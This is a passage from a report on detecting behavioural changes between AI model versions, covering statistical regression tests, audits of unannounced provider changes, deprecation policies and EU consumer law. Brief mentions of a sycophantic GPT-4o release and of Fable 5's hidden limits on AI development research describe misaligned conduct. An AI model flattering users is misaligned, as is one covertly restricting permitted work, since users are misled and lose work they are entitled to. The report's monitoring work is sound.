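| **Safeguard:** Fable 5's limits on AI development, June 2026 | Yes, in the system card | No, until Anthropic agreed to show it | Researchers | Anthropic gave way within 2 days | The limit was intentional |
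| **Serving software:** Claude, August 2025 | No; Anthropic didn't know | No | Users | About a month | Claude often recovered from single mistakes, and symptoms varied by hardware |

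## Testing for behavioural change between model versions

The companies' own tests missed several of these faults. Developers of downstream applications also have to test models, because they must move to newer versions when providers retire old ones. The usual method is to give both versions the same test questions, or *items*, and compare their average scores. The average doesn't show which items the new version handles worse, and an application may depend on those items. Checking items individually is hard because a model that answers a question correctly now may get it wrong a minute later.

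### Why one run per item misleads

An item's *pass probability* is the chance that the model answers it correctly on one try. Suppose it is 0.9 under both versions. If a developer runs the item once on each version, the chance that the old one answers correctly and the new one doesn't is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the new version's pass probability is only 0.7, that chance rises to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

A flip from right to wrong is three times as likely for the worse item, but this helps little when most items haven't changed. Take 1,000 items with a pass probability of 0.9 under the old version, and suppose that 100 of them fall to 0.7:

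| | Items | Expected flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 900 | 81 |
| Worse | 100 | 27 |

Only a quarter of the 108 flips come from items that really got worse, and the other 73 regressions don't show up at all.

Real models give similar results. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 items 50 times on each of three versions of GPT, then picked one run of each at random to see what a single try would have shown. Across all comparisons, the single runs produced 175 flips from right to wrong. The full data confirmed 87 of these as reliable regressions, while 8 were on items that had reliably improved. The single runs missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. An earlier study they cite, which used ten runs per item on smaller models, found that single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

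### Repeated runs and what to do with them

Xu and Wu's procedure has five parts.

1. **Repeated sampling.** Run each item K times on each version and estimate its pass probability as the number of correct answers divided by K. The typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true pass probability. If p is 0.9, the error is 0.30 with one run, 0.09 with ten and 0.04 with fifty.
2. **The Fisher exact test.** This asks how easily luck could explain the difference between the versions. Let R be the number of correct answers from both versions together. If the version made no difference, those R answers would be scattered at random among the 2K runs, and the chance that exactly x of them came from the old version would be C(K, x) × C(K, R − x) / C(2K, R). Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Add up the chances of the observed split and every split that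 is no more likely. The total is the *p-value*, and a small one means that luck is a poor explanation.
3. **False-discovery control.** Among 300 unchanged items, up to 15 could have p-values below 0.05 by luck. To allow for this, sort the p-values of all m items from smallest to largest and find the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m. Flag the items up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged items should then be false alarms.
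4. **A minimum effect size.** Keep a flagged item only if its estimated pass probability has moved by at least 0.2. With enough runs, even a fall from 90% to 89% would pass the Fisher test, but few developers would care about it.
5. **The permutation check.** For each item, pool the 2K results, shuffle them, deal K to each version and repeat the tests. The version labels now mean nothing, so every flagged item is a false alarm. Do this 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the share of items flagged. The share in the real data has to be higher than that.

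An item that passes is *reliably better* or *reliably worse*. If an item doesn't pass, Xu and Wu call it *practically equivalent* when the 95% confidence interval for the change in its pass probability lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

The number of runs makes a great difference to the Fisher test. These are the p-values for an item that goes from right to wrong in a single run, and for one that falls from 90% to 70% correct in ten or fifty:

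| Runs on each version | Old version correct | New version correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 45 | 35 | 0.023 |

Xu and Wu report that single runs detected none of the 457 reliable changes they found. This is weaker evidence against single-run testing than it seems, because comparing two single runs can never give a small p-value, however much the models differ. Their comparison of flips is more informative.

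Even 50 runs may not be enough for the item in the last row. If about 60 items in a set of 300 have changed, the false-discovery rule sets the cut-off at 0.05 × 60/300 = 0.01, and the item's p-value of 0.023 is too high. To meet the cut-off, the new version would have to get 33 or fewer right out of 50. For this reason, few of the smaller changes in Xu and Wu's results passed the Fisher test, and lowering the minimum effect size from 20 points to 10 raised the share of changed items by at most 2 percentage points.

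### Three versions of GPT compared

Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol between 30 July and 13 August 2026. They changed only the model name in each request, as a developer might when upgrading. The 900 items came from three public test sets: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 hard olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that set exact rules for the answer. They ran each item 50 times on each version, which produced 135,000 responses.

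| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
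| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

In all nine comparisons, some items improved and others got worse. The average rose in six of them, by up to 7.3 points, yet between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items in those six became reliably worse. The worst case was the instruction test in the move from 5.4 to 5.5, where the average rose by 1.9 points and a developer who checked only the average would have missed 25 prompts that the new version handled reliably worse. The permutation check gave a 95th percentile of zero in every comparison, so chance variation in individual runs can't explain these shares.

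Some changes reversed at the next upgrade. In mathematics, 23% of items changed reliably between 5.4 and 5.5, and 24% changed reliably between 5.5 and Sol, but only 15% differed reliably between 5.4 and Sol. A company that skipped 5.5 would have seen fewer changes than one that adopted every version.

The versions also differed in how many tokens they used. Xu and Wu set the reasoning effort to medium for all three, but the average mathematics problem took 8,098 tokens with GPT-5.4 and 4,150 with GPT-5.5. As with scikit-learn's `gamma='scale'`, specifying a setting by name doesn't guarantee that its effect will stay the same between versions.

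The shares in the table are probably higher than most developers would find in their own tests, because Xu and Wu screened eleven test sets and chose those with the most items that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. An item that every version always answers correctly can't show a change. The study also covers only one company's models and only 100 mathematics problems, so 6% of those is six problems.

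Xu and Wu don't discuss a weakness in the order of their runs. They collected all the answers from GPT-5.4 first, then all those from GPT-5.5, then all those from Sol. If a temporary fault like Claude's in August 2025 had affected OpenAI's computers during one of those periods, it would look like a difference between versions, and the permutation check wouldn't reveal it. Nothing suggests this happened, but alternating between the versions would have ruled it out.

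### Answers that fail only on format

The 3.9-point fall on the instruction test between GPT-5.5 and Sol depends almost entirely on which of the test set's two official scoring methods is used. Strict scoring checks each answer exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring applies the same checks after tidying up the formatting in a few fixed ways. Under loose scoring, the average fell by only 0.04 points.

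Each version gave 15,000 answers on this test. The number that failed under both kinds of scoring was nearly the same, 4,528 with GPT-5.5 and 4,534 with Sol, but the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352.

Whether a formatting change matters depends on who or what reads the answer. Suppose a shop's software looks for a line that starts with `TOTAL:` and the new model puts asterisks in front of the word to make it bold. A person would still read the same total, but the software wouldn't find it. The upgrade is a breaking change for that shop, even though the model's arithmetic is as good as ever. The asterisks wouldn't affect a shop whose software ignores them.

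Developers therefore need to score test answers by the rules their own software applies. A tolerant parser might have avoided nearly all of the average loss here. But 0.04 points is also an average, and Xu and Wu classify individual items only under strict scoring, so a tolerant application could still have failed some items it used to pass and passed others it used to fail.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

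A dispute about GPT-4 in 2023 depended on a similar distinction. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several kinds of task. Some results improved and others got worse. The result that attracted most attention, reported in the first version of the paper, was that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

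In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They explained that a model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. They also noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared.

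Critics were right that the original test couldn't be used to distinguish mathematical ability from always giving the same answer. The paper's later abstract describes a test of prime against composite numbers, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. With equal numbers of each, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the March version was probably doing more than guessing. The lower score doesn't prove that the June version had lost the ability, because a different prompt might have brought it out. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

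Until somebody rewrites the prompt, a lost ability and a changed behaviour do the same damage to a downstream application. If the model still has the ability, a new prompt may be enough to fix the application; otherwise the developers have to stay on the old version or find another model.

A *negative flip* is an item that a model gets right before an update and wrong afterwards. In 2024, researchers at Apple published MUSCLE, a method for reducing negative flips. According to Xu and Wu, it trains the new version to remain compatible with the old one. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, so customers of a served model still have to test for negative flips.

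### An application in search

Search engine developers use AI models to grade how relevant a document is to a search, which saves paying people to do it. The model gives a grade from 0 to 3, and the developers can check a sample against human grades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) tests model upgrades on this task, using the same prompts for 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models.

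The move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had opposite effects on two kinds of prompt for grading documents. UMBRELA asks the model for a grade directly. EXAM asks it to rate how well the document answers a list of questions about the search topic, and works out the grade from those ratings. On searches from 2019, the share of grades that matched human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with UMBRELA but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with EXAM. A general statement that the new model is better or worse would have misled developers using one of the two prompts.

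In the same upgrade, 28% of UMBRELA grades went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this as over a quarter of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades, because losing 28% of the correct ones couldn't have lowered accuracy by the more than 20 points they report. The new model therefore got nearly half of the older model's correct grades wrong. Upgrades that raised the average caused smaller losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but 5.7% of its UMBRELA grades were wrong where the older model's had been right.

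The small figures are less certain, because the main results come from one run per item. Yu and colleagues set the randomness to zero and repeated the Gemini Flash tests three times on the 2019 data, and average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. But flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so this doesn't show that the individual grades were stable. Random flips could account for some of the 2.3% of grades that got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but they can't explain a loss of 28%.

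To find out why grades had got worse, Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini models. With UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one detail, in 31.3% of cases. With EXAM, in 18.3% of cases the newer model's reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted that reasoning. These explanations are tentative, since Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under test and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand. The study also covers only one task.

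### Testing by type of risk

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that developers group their tests by what could go wrong and set a separate pass mark for each group, so that a gain in one group can't make up for a loss in another. For a program that writes code, they suggest that at least 95% of database functions should pass their tests, all output in the JSON data format should be valid, and no code should contain a security fault. If a new version misses any mark, a person reviews it before the application starts using it.

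They published a small trial of the idea in April 2026, typing 25 prompts by hand into the web version of Claude three to five times for each of seven models. Results varied more between models on tasks with structured output than on database and login code. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data. Problems like these can easily stop an application from working without affecting a model's score on a test of general ability.

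Chishti and colleagues also noticed that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suggest that Anthropic may have made an unannounced change, but the failure is weak evidence of one. If the pass probability was 0.9 on both days, five passes followed by at least one failure in the next five runs would happen about 24% of the time (0.59 × 0.41).

The same arithmetic makes a pass mark of 100% hard to verify. A model that produces valid JSON in 50 out of 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough.

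### Detecting an unannounced change from outside

In most of these studies the researchers knew which two versions they were comparing. When a provider changes a model without telling anyone, outsiders have to infer the change from the model's responses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a paper from October 2026, describes one such case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

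The cheapest check is to record the model name returned with each response, which adds no cost. This would have revealed Google's redirect of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first day. But Chishti and colleagues complain that providers rarely disclose version identifiers, and a name can't reveal changes to the software or settings behind it.

**Comparing outputs.** Another approach is to collect two sets of answers to the same prompts and test whether one model could have produced both. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. They then calculate

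distance = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If the same model wrote both sets, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, so the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, one can shuffle the answers between the sets and recalculate the distance, as in Xu and Wu's permutation check.

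Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had deliberately altered, for example by *quantizing* them (storing the weights less precisely to save money). With a false-alarm rate of 5% and ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the alterations. In the summer of 2024 they used it on 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, with Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven gave significantly different answers, and each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. Outsiders don't have reference weights for models like GPT or Claude, so they have to compare a service's answers with its own earlier ones.

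The method often misses small changes. In one experiment in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, usually about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Differences in serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different. This would be a false positive for someone checking the weights, but a developer may still want to know about it.

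**Tracking token probabilities.** Some providers will return the probabilities from which the model picked each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so they average them over several requests. The difference between two periods is

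S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average values for token i in each period and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again gives the p-value.

They compared the method with two others on 290 slightly altered models. The detection score below is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

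| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of outputs | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

One letter works well because most updates alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities slightly for nearly any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none in 19 services from OpenAI. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

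*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes in a model without seeing its token probabilities. The method uses prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness set to zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts tiny variations in the computation make it alternate between the two. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. To find such prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that give more than one answer.

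Checking a single prompt three times would cause many false alarms, because when two tokens are equally likely, the same one comes up all three times in 25% of cases (2 × (1/2)³). The method therefore combines five prompts. In tests on altered models, it reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 for $67 a year for the best other method that needed only the output.

When monitoring live services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also required a change to last at least four days. They found changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One was confirmed by Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The researchers could find suitable prompts for about 78% of the services they tried. The method also requires control over randomness, which the GPT versions in Xu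 and Wu's study don't allow.

**The newest results.** In October 2026 Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published a test for *relays*, companies that resell access to other companies' models. It asks a model to choose from a short list, such as a set of letters, numbers or colours. Models have marked preferences in such choices, and the preferences differ from model to model. The procedure is as follows:

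1. Put five such questions to the genuine model 1,000 times each and store the counts.
2. Put each question to the relay 50 times.
3. For each question, compare the counts with a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the possible answers.
4. Combine the five p-values in a way that lets one very small value count heavily, since a substitute may give itself away on only one question.

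Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 current models. For the four models whose costs they examined, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, at $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. That success rate includes 15 substitutes for each genuine model, so it is a poor measure of false alarms, which the test is designed to keep at 5%.

The test also reacts to changes that don't alter the model. Adding a neutral system prompt or slightly adjusting the randomness sometimes made it reject a genuine model. Larger changes, such as adding a persona, made it reject GPT-6 Sol every time, but some never made it reject Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash. *AgentProv* (2026) describes an alternative that records which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, on the theory that a hidden system prompt affects this choice less than it affects the wording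 of an answer.

Tests of this kind can miss changes that affect only some requests. The ChatGPT router that caused complaints in 2025 acted on emotional conversations, so a request to pick a colour would never have triggered it. When Claude's serving fault began, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so an audit of 250 requests would have included about two affected ones. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests that a relay diverts to another model, but only in simulations where the relay diverts requests at random.

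Detecting a change doesn't show that the model has got worse. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a programming test, the distance between two services' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. A developer who gets an alert still has to run the application's own tests.

These methods also don't reveal the cause of a change. New weights, a different system prompt and a new type of chip can all shift the same probabilities. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors services by sending 800 short requests every few hours. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, quantization or different serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. When it flagged a change at the provider Parasail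 in December 2025, the company explained that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. But when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in the summer of 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share the details.

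## What AI developers announce, promise and are required to disclose

Outside tests partly substitute for information the provider already has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules about which model names stay fixed and how much warning they give before retiring a model. Their commitments about models still in service are vaguer, and the law adds fewer requirements than one might expect.

### Fixed names, aliases and notice periods

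The table is based on OpenAI's retirement page (November 2026), Anthropic's *Model deprecations* (December 2026), Google's guide to its model names (July 2026), and Google's later release notes. To *deprecate* a model is to announce that it will be retired.

| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 | Google's Gemini API, July to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names for one version | Dated names, such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Dated names up to Claude 4.5; undated ones since, such as `claude-opus-4-6` | "Stable" names, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, which "usually don't change" |
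| Aliases | Undated names, such as `gpt-5` | Undated forms of the older names, such as `claude-opus-4-5` | `latest` names, such as `gemini-flash-latest` |
| What "preview" permits | Retirement at much shorter notice, such as two weeks | No general rule; the notice period covers only publicly released models | Tighter usage limits, and retirement at two weeks' notice |
| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months, or three for specialised and image models | 60 days | None given for stable names; two weeks for previews |
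| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |
| What a fixed name leaves open | Serving software, and ChatGPT's settings and router | Serving software, and the settings the API accepts | Default settings, and the model itself if Google redirects the name |

A fixed model name is supposed to mean fixed weights, but an application also depends on the API. Anthropic versions its API separately, and from the version dated 21 October 2026 onward, the API rejects any request that sets `temperature`, which controls randomness. Google deprecated the same setting in July. Developers will notice an error, but they also lose a way to check for changes, because some outside tests work only with randomness set to zero.

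Google Cloud reported in one line of its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* that the default thinking level of an image model had "changed to Minimal". The line doesn't give the previous level or the effect on the images. Applications that had set the level themselves should have been unaffected.

It isn't always clear which model names a shutdown notice covers. In June 2026 OpenAI told developers that it would shut down `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, and one developer asked in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, whether the undated name `gpt-5-mini` would keep working. In August, OpenAI's retirement page, *Deprecations*, listed only the dated name. By November OpenAI had added `gpt-5-mini`, which meant that it would be shut down too.

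### Do the companies keep to their notice periods?

According to its own list, Anthropic has given at least 60 days' notice of every model retirement since September 2024. Customers used to get much more than that minimum, with about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but all six announcements since December 2025 gave between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each current model, usually a year after release. That date is more useful to someone choosing a model than the 60-day minimum.

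OpenAI has departed from its policy at least once. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions would shut down three months later, on 14 January. The policy on the same page promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and OpenAI cites neither reason on that page. The policy allows three months' notice for specialised models, but its examples are chat, coding and research variants, and GPT-4.1 is none of these. The six-month promise was already on the page in August, before the announcement.

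OpenAI did change another part of the policy. In August the three-month notice category covered only specialised variants, but by November it also included image models. On 10 November OpenAI gave users of `gpt-image-2` three months' notice, whereas earlier that year it had given six months for the previous image models. The page lists retirements by date but doesn't record when the policy changed.

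The recommended replacements change as well. In August, OpenAI advised users of GPT-5 mini to move to `gpt-5.6-terra`, but by November it had changed its advice to `gpt-6.1-terra`. A team that started testing early may therefore have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended by the time GPT-5 mini was due to shut down. OpenAI also planned to close Evals, its service for running such tests, on 30 November, 11 days before GPT-5's shutdown date.

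People who use ChatGPT directly get less warning than developers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, but keep them in the API. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once and brought it back because some subscribers said they needed more time.

Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it shuts down a preview model, but it gave only 11 days for `gemini-3-pro-preview`. It announced in its changelog on 26 February 2026 that the model would shut down on 9 March. A developer pointed out the short notice in the discussion under Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* and asked for a delay until at least 12 March, but Google shut the model down on the 9th.

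Three extra days probably wouldn't have helped most users much. Several people in the discussion couldn't use the replacement at all. One paying customer had received nothing but "unavailable" errors from it for days. Others found it worse at fiction or Japanese, and one person didn't know how to check which model their code was calling.

Someone apparently on Google's staff warned in the discussion that requests for the old model name would return an error after 9 March. According to the changelog, Google instead pointed the old name at `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. Developers who were waiting for an error before updating would instead have received answers from that model, which some of them had been trying to avoid.

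Google has since redirected stable names too. The last three rows come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

| Name requested | First notice in the changelog | Redirected | Model that answers instead | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | 8 October 2026 | 8 October | Gemini 3.6 Flash | None |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | 8 October | 8 October | Gemini 3.8 Flash | None |
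| `gemini-2.5-pro` | 2 November | 1 December | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 days |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | 2 November | 1 December | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 29 days |
| `gemini-4-argon` | 1 December | 15 December | Gemini 4 Carbon | 14 days |

In July, Google's guide advised most production applications to use a specific stable model and gave `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example. By October, developers who had followed that example were being redirected to a different model (first row). Google may have emailed affected customers earlier, but anyone relying on the changelog learned of the redirect on the day it happened. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks.

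Google now redirects requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to a model from its cheaper Flash line. It warned that the new model no longer accepts certain settings, or requests in which the developer has written the beginning of the model's answer. Applications that use these features may get an error that reveals the change, but simpler ones will keep running without one. In September, 45 days before giving notice, Google had written that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available "until further notice".

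Even Google doesn't always use these redirects. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, advises customers on fixing "errors caused by models reaching their retirement dates". Such errors are unpleasant for developers, but they show on the day of retirement that the old model has gone.

Google promises to email users two weeks before it changes the model behind a `latest` alias. On 19 May 2026 it released Gemini 3.5 Flash and pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to it the same day. Even a developer who received the email on time couldn't have tested the final model through the public API before their application started using it.

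### What each kind of announcement tells a developer

Release notes are the most common kind of disclosure. They record new features and retirements well, and providers increasingly publish retirement dates in a form that software can read. OpenAI's API, for example, can return a `shutdown_date` for each model, so a developer can write a program that checks it daily. There is no equivalent field for changes in a model's behaviour.

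Whether people see a note about a model update depends on which product they use. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, developers could read about it in a blog post and in Google's changelog. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app, which most ordinary users would have been using, didn't indicate the change.

Some release notes do describe behaviour. In a short notice about Gemini 4 Argon, Google warns that the model's replacement can use more tokens thinking about complex tasks, which may make answers slower and more expensive. Google advises developers to check their limits on output length and waiting time before the switch.

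**A migration guide.** Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* would have been useful to anyone whose requests for 3.7 Flash were redirected in October. It compares the two models on seven standard tests:

| Test | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 81.6% | 90.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 60.4% | 61.6% |
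| SWE-Atlas (software engineering) | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| τ³-bench Banking (customer service) | 30.9% | 38.1% |
| CharXiv (reading charts) | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| GDP.pdf (working with documents) | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 45.7% | 45.4% |

A developer could learn from this that the new model was much better at command-line work and about the same at expert questions. Google deserves some credit for including a test on which the score fell. But the scores are only averages, and none of the seven tests covers how often the model refuses requests or how it grades search results, the task Yu and colleagues used to compare the same two versions.

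Guides are usually more helpful about the interface. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* tells developers to replace `thinking_budget`, a number of tokens, with `thinking_level`, a choice from a short list. It also warns that the model no longer accepts a conversation that ends with the model's own turn. Developers can follow these instructions directly, but a named level doesn't correspond exactly to a number of tokens, so those who had chosen a budget carefully can't keep it.

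Google's September 2026 note about its Antigravity coding agent also covers changes to developers' code in detail, but not changes in the agent's behaviour. It gives developers who run the agent's tools on their own machines a table of every renamed command. Google tells those who only read the agent's final answers to update the agent's name, adding that "nothing else changes". That is true of their code, but the new agent may well give different answers.

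System cards describe a model's abilities and safety tests in detail, often over hundreds of pages. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it publishes them for "big new launches", and most of the changes that caused trouble weren't big launches. A card also informs only the people who read it, as with Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research.

Published system prompts let readers compare versions word by word. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024, though these don't apply to applications that use the API. A prompt's effects can be hard to predict from its text, and even Anthropic's staff didn't foresee the effect of the word limits added to Claude Code's prompt. Still, an outsider who noticed the change would have known where to look if results got worse.

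**Behaviour specifications** describe how a company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its specification, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. The company reasoned that more capable models need to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. That may be right, but the change leaves developers with fewer specific statements to compare an answer with.

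A specification also describes how a model is intended to behave, and the model may not always behave that way. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Developers can cite the spec to argue that a behaviour is a fault, but they can't predict from it what a particular snapshot will do.

### Two promises and their record

After withdrawing that version, OpenAI published a post listing planned improvements, which included a promise to "proactively communicate" about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. In the post's closing list of lessons, OpenAI made a weaker promise, writing "we'll try to communicate even subtle changes" that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT.

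OpenAI's later conduct fits the weaker version better. It announced some changes, including its plan to reroute sensitive conversations, but did not say when the rerouting would start.

The clearest failure was the cut to ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026, which OpenAI didn't disclose until 25 days later. The second version of the promise covers any change that affects users. The first version arguably covers only updates to models, not changes to settings like this one, but users have little reason to care about the distinction.

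This record can't show how often OpenAI kept its word. Changes that nobody announced and nobody noticed don't appear in it.

Anthropic's promises of April 2026 followed the three faults in Claude Code and were mostly about testing. The company said that it would:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and test the effect of individual lines;
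- restrict changes meant for one model to that model;
- add longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable;
- have more of its staff use exactly the same version of the program as the public.

These measures closely match what went wrong. Staff had missed the lost-reasoning bug partly because they used a different version of the program, and the first evaluations of the word limits had been too narrow. But nearly all of this work happens inside the company, so customers can't tell whether Anthropic is doing it. A gradual release can also make faults harder to diagnose, as happened with Chrome's cookie change.

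Anthropic said that it had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and that it would explain its product decisions on X and GitHub. Those explanations could come before or after a decision takes effect. Anthropic didn't promise to tell users whenever the system prompt changed, which one of its critics had asked for.

The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits came seven weeks later. The limits broke none of the April promises, which concerned Claude Code and not the safeguards on a new model. But users had much the same complaint, because they again couldn't tell why an answer was poor. Anthropic had dealt with the causes of its last incident without adopting a general rule about making changes visible.

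### What the law requires

Three laws come close to covering this subject, but none clearly requires a provider to warn a business customer before making a small change to a model's behaviour.

**Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770** protects consumers, meaning people who buy digital services for purposes outside their trade or profession. It applies to services supplied over a period, such as a monthly chatbot subscription. A company may change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it up to the agreed standard only if:

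1. the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
2. the consumer pays nothing extra;
3. the company informs the consumer of the change in a clear and comprehensible way.

If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's use of the service, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

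Article 19 therefore covers small changes, but only through the third condition. If a chatbot starts giving slightly shorter answers and this counts as a modification, the company has to tell its customers, but can do so on the day of the change. The directive doesn't define "modification", so a company could dispute whether an adjustment to a model's weights or prompt is one. It can also avoid that question by arguing that it was correcting a fault.

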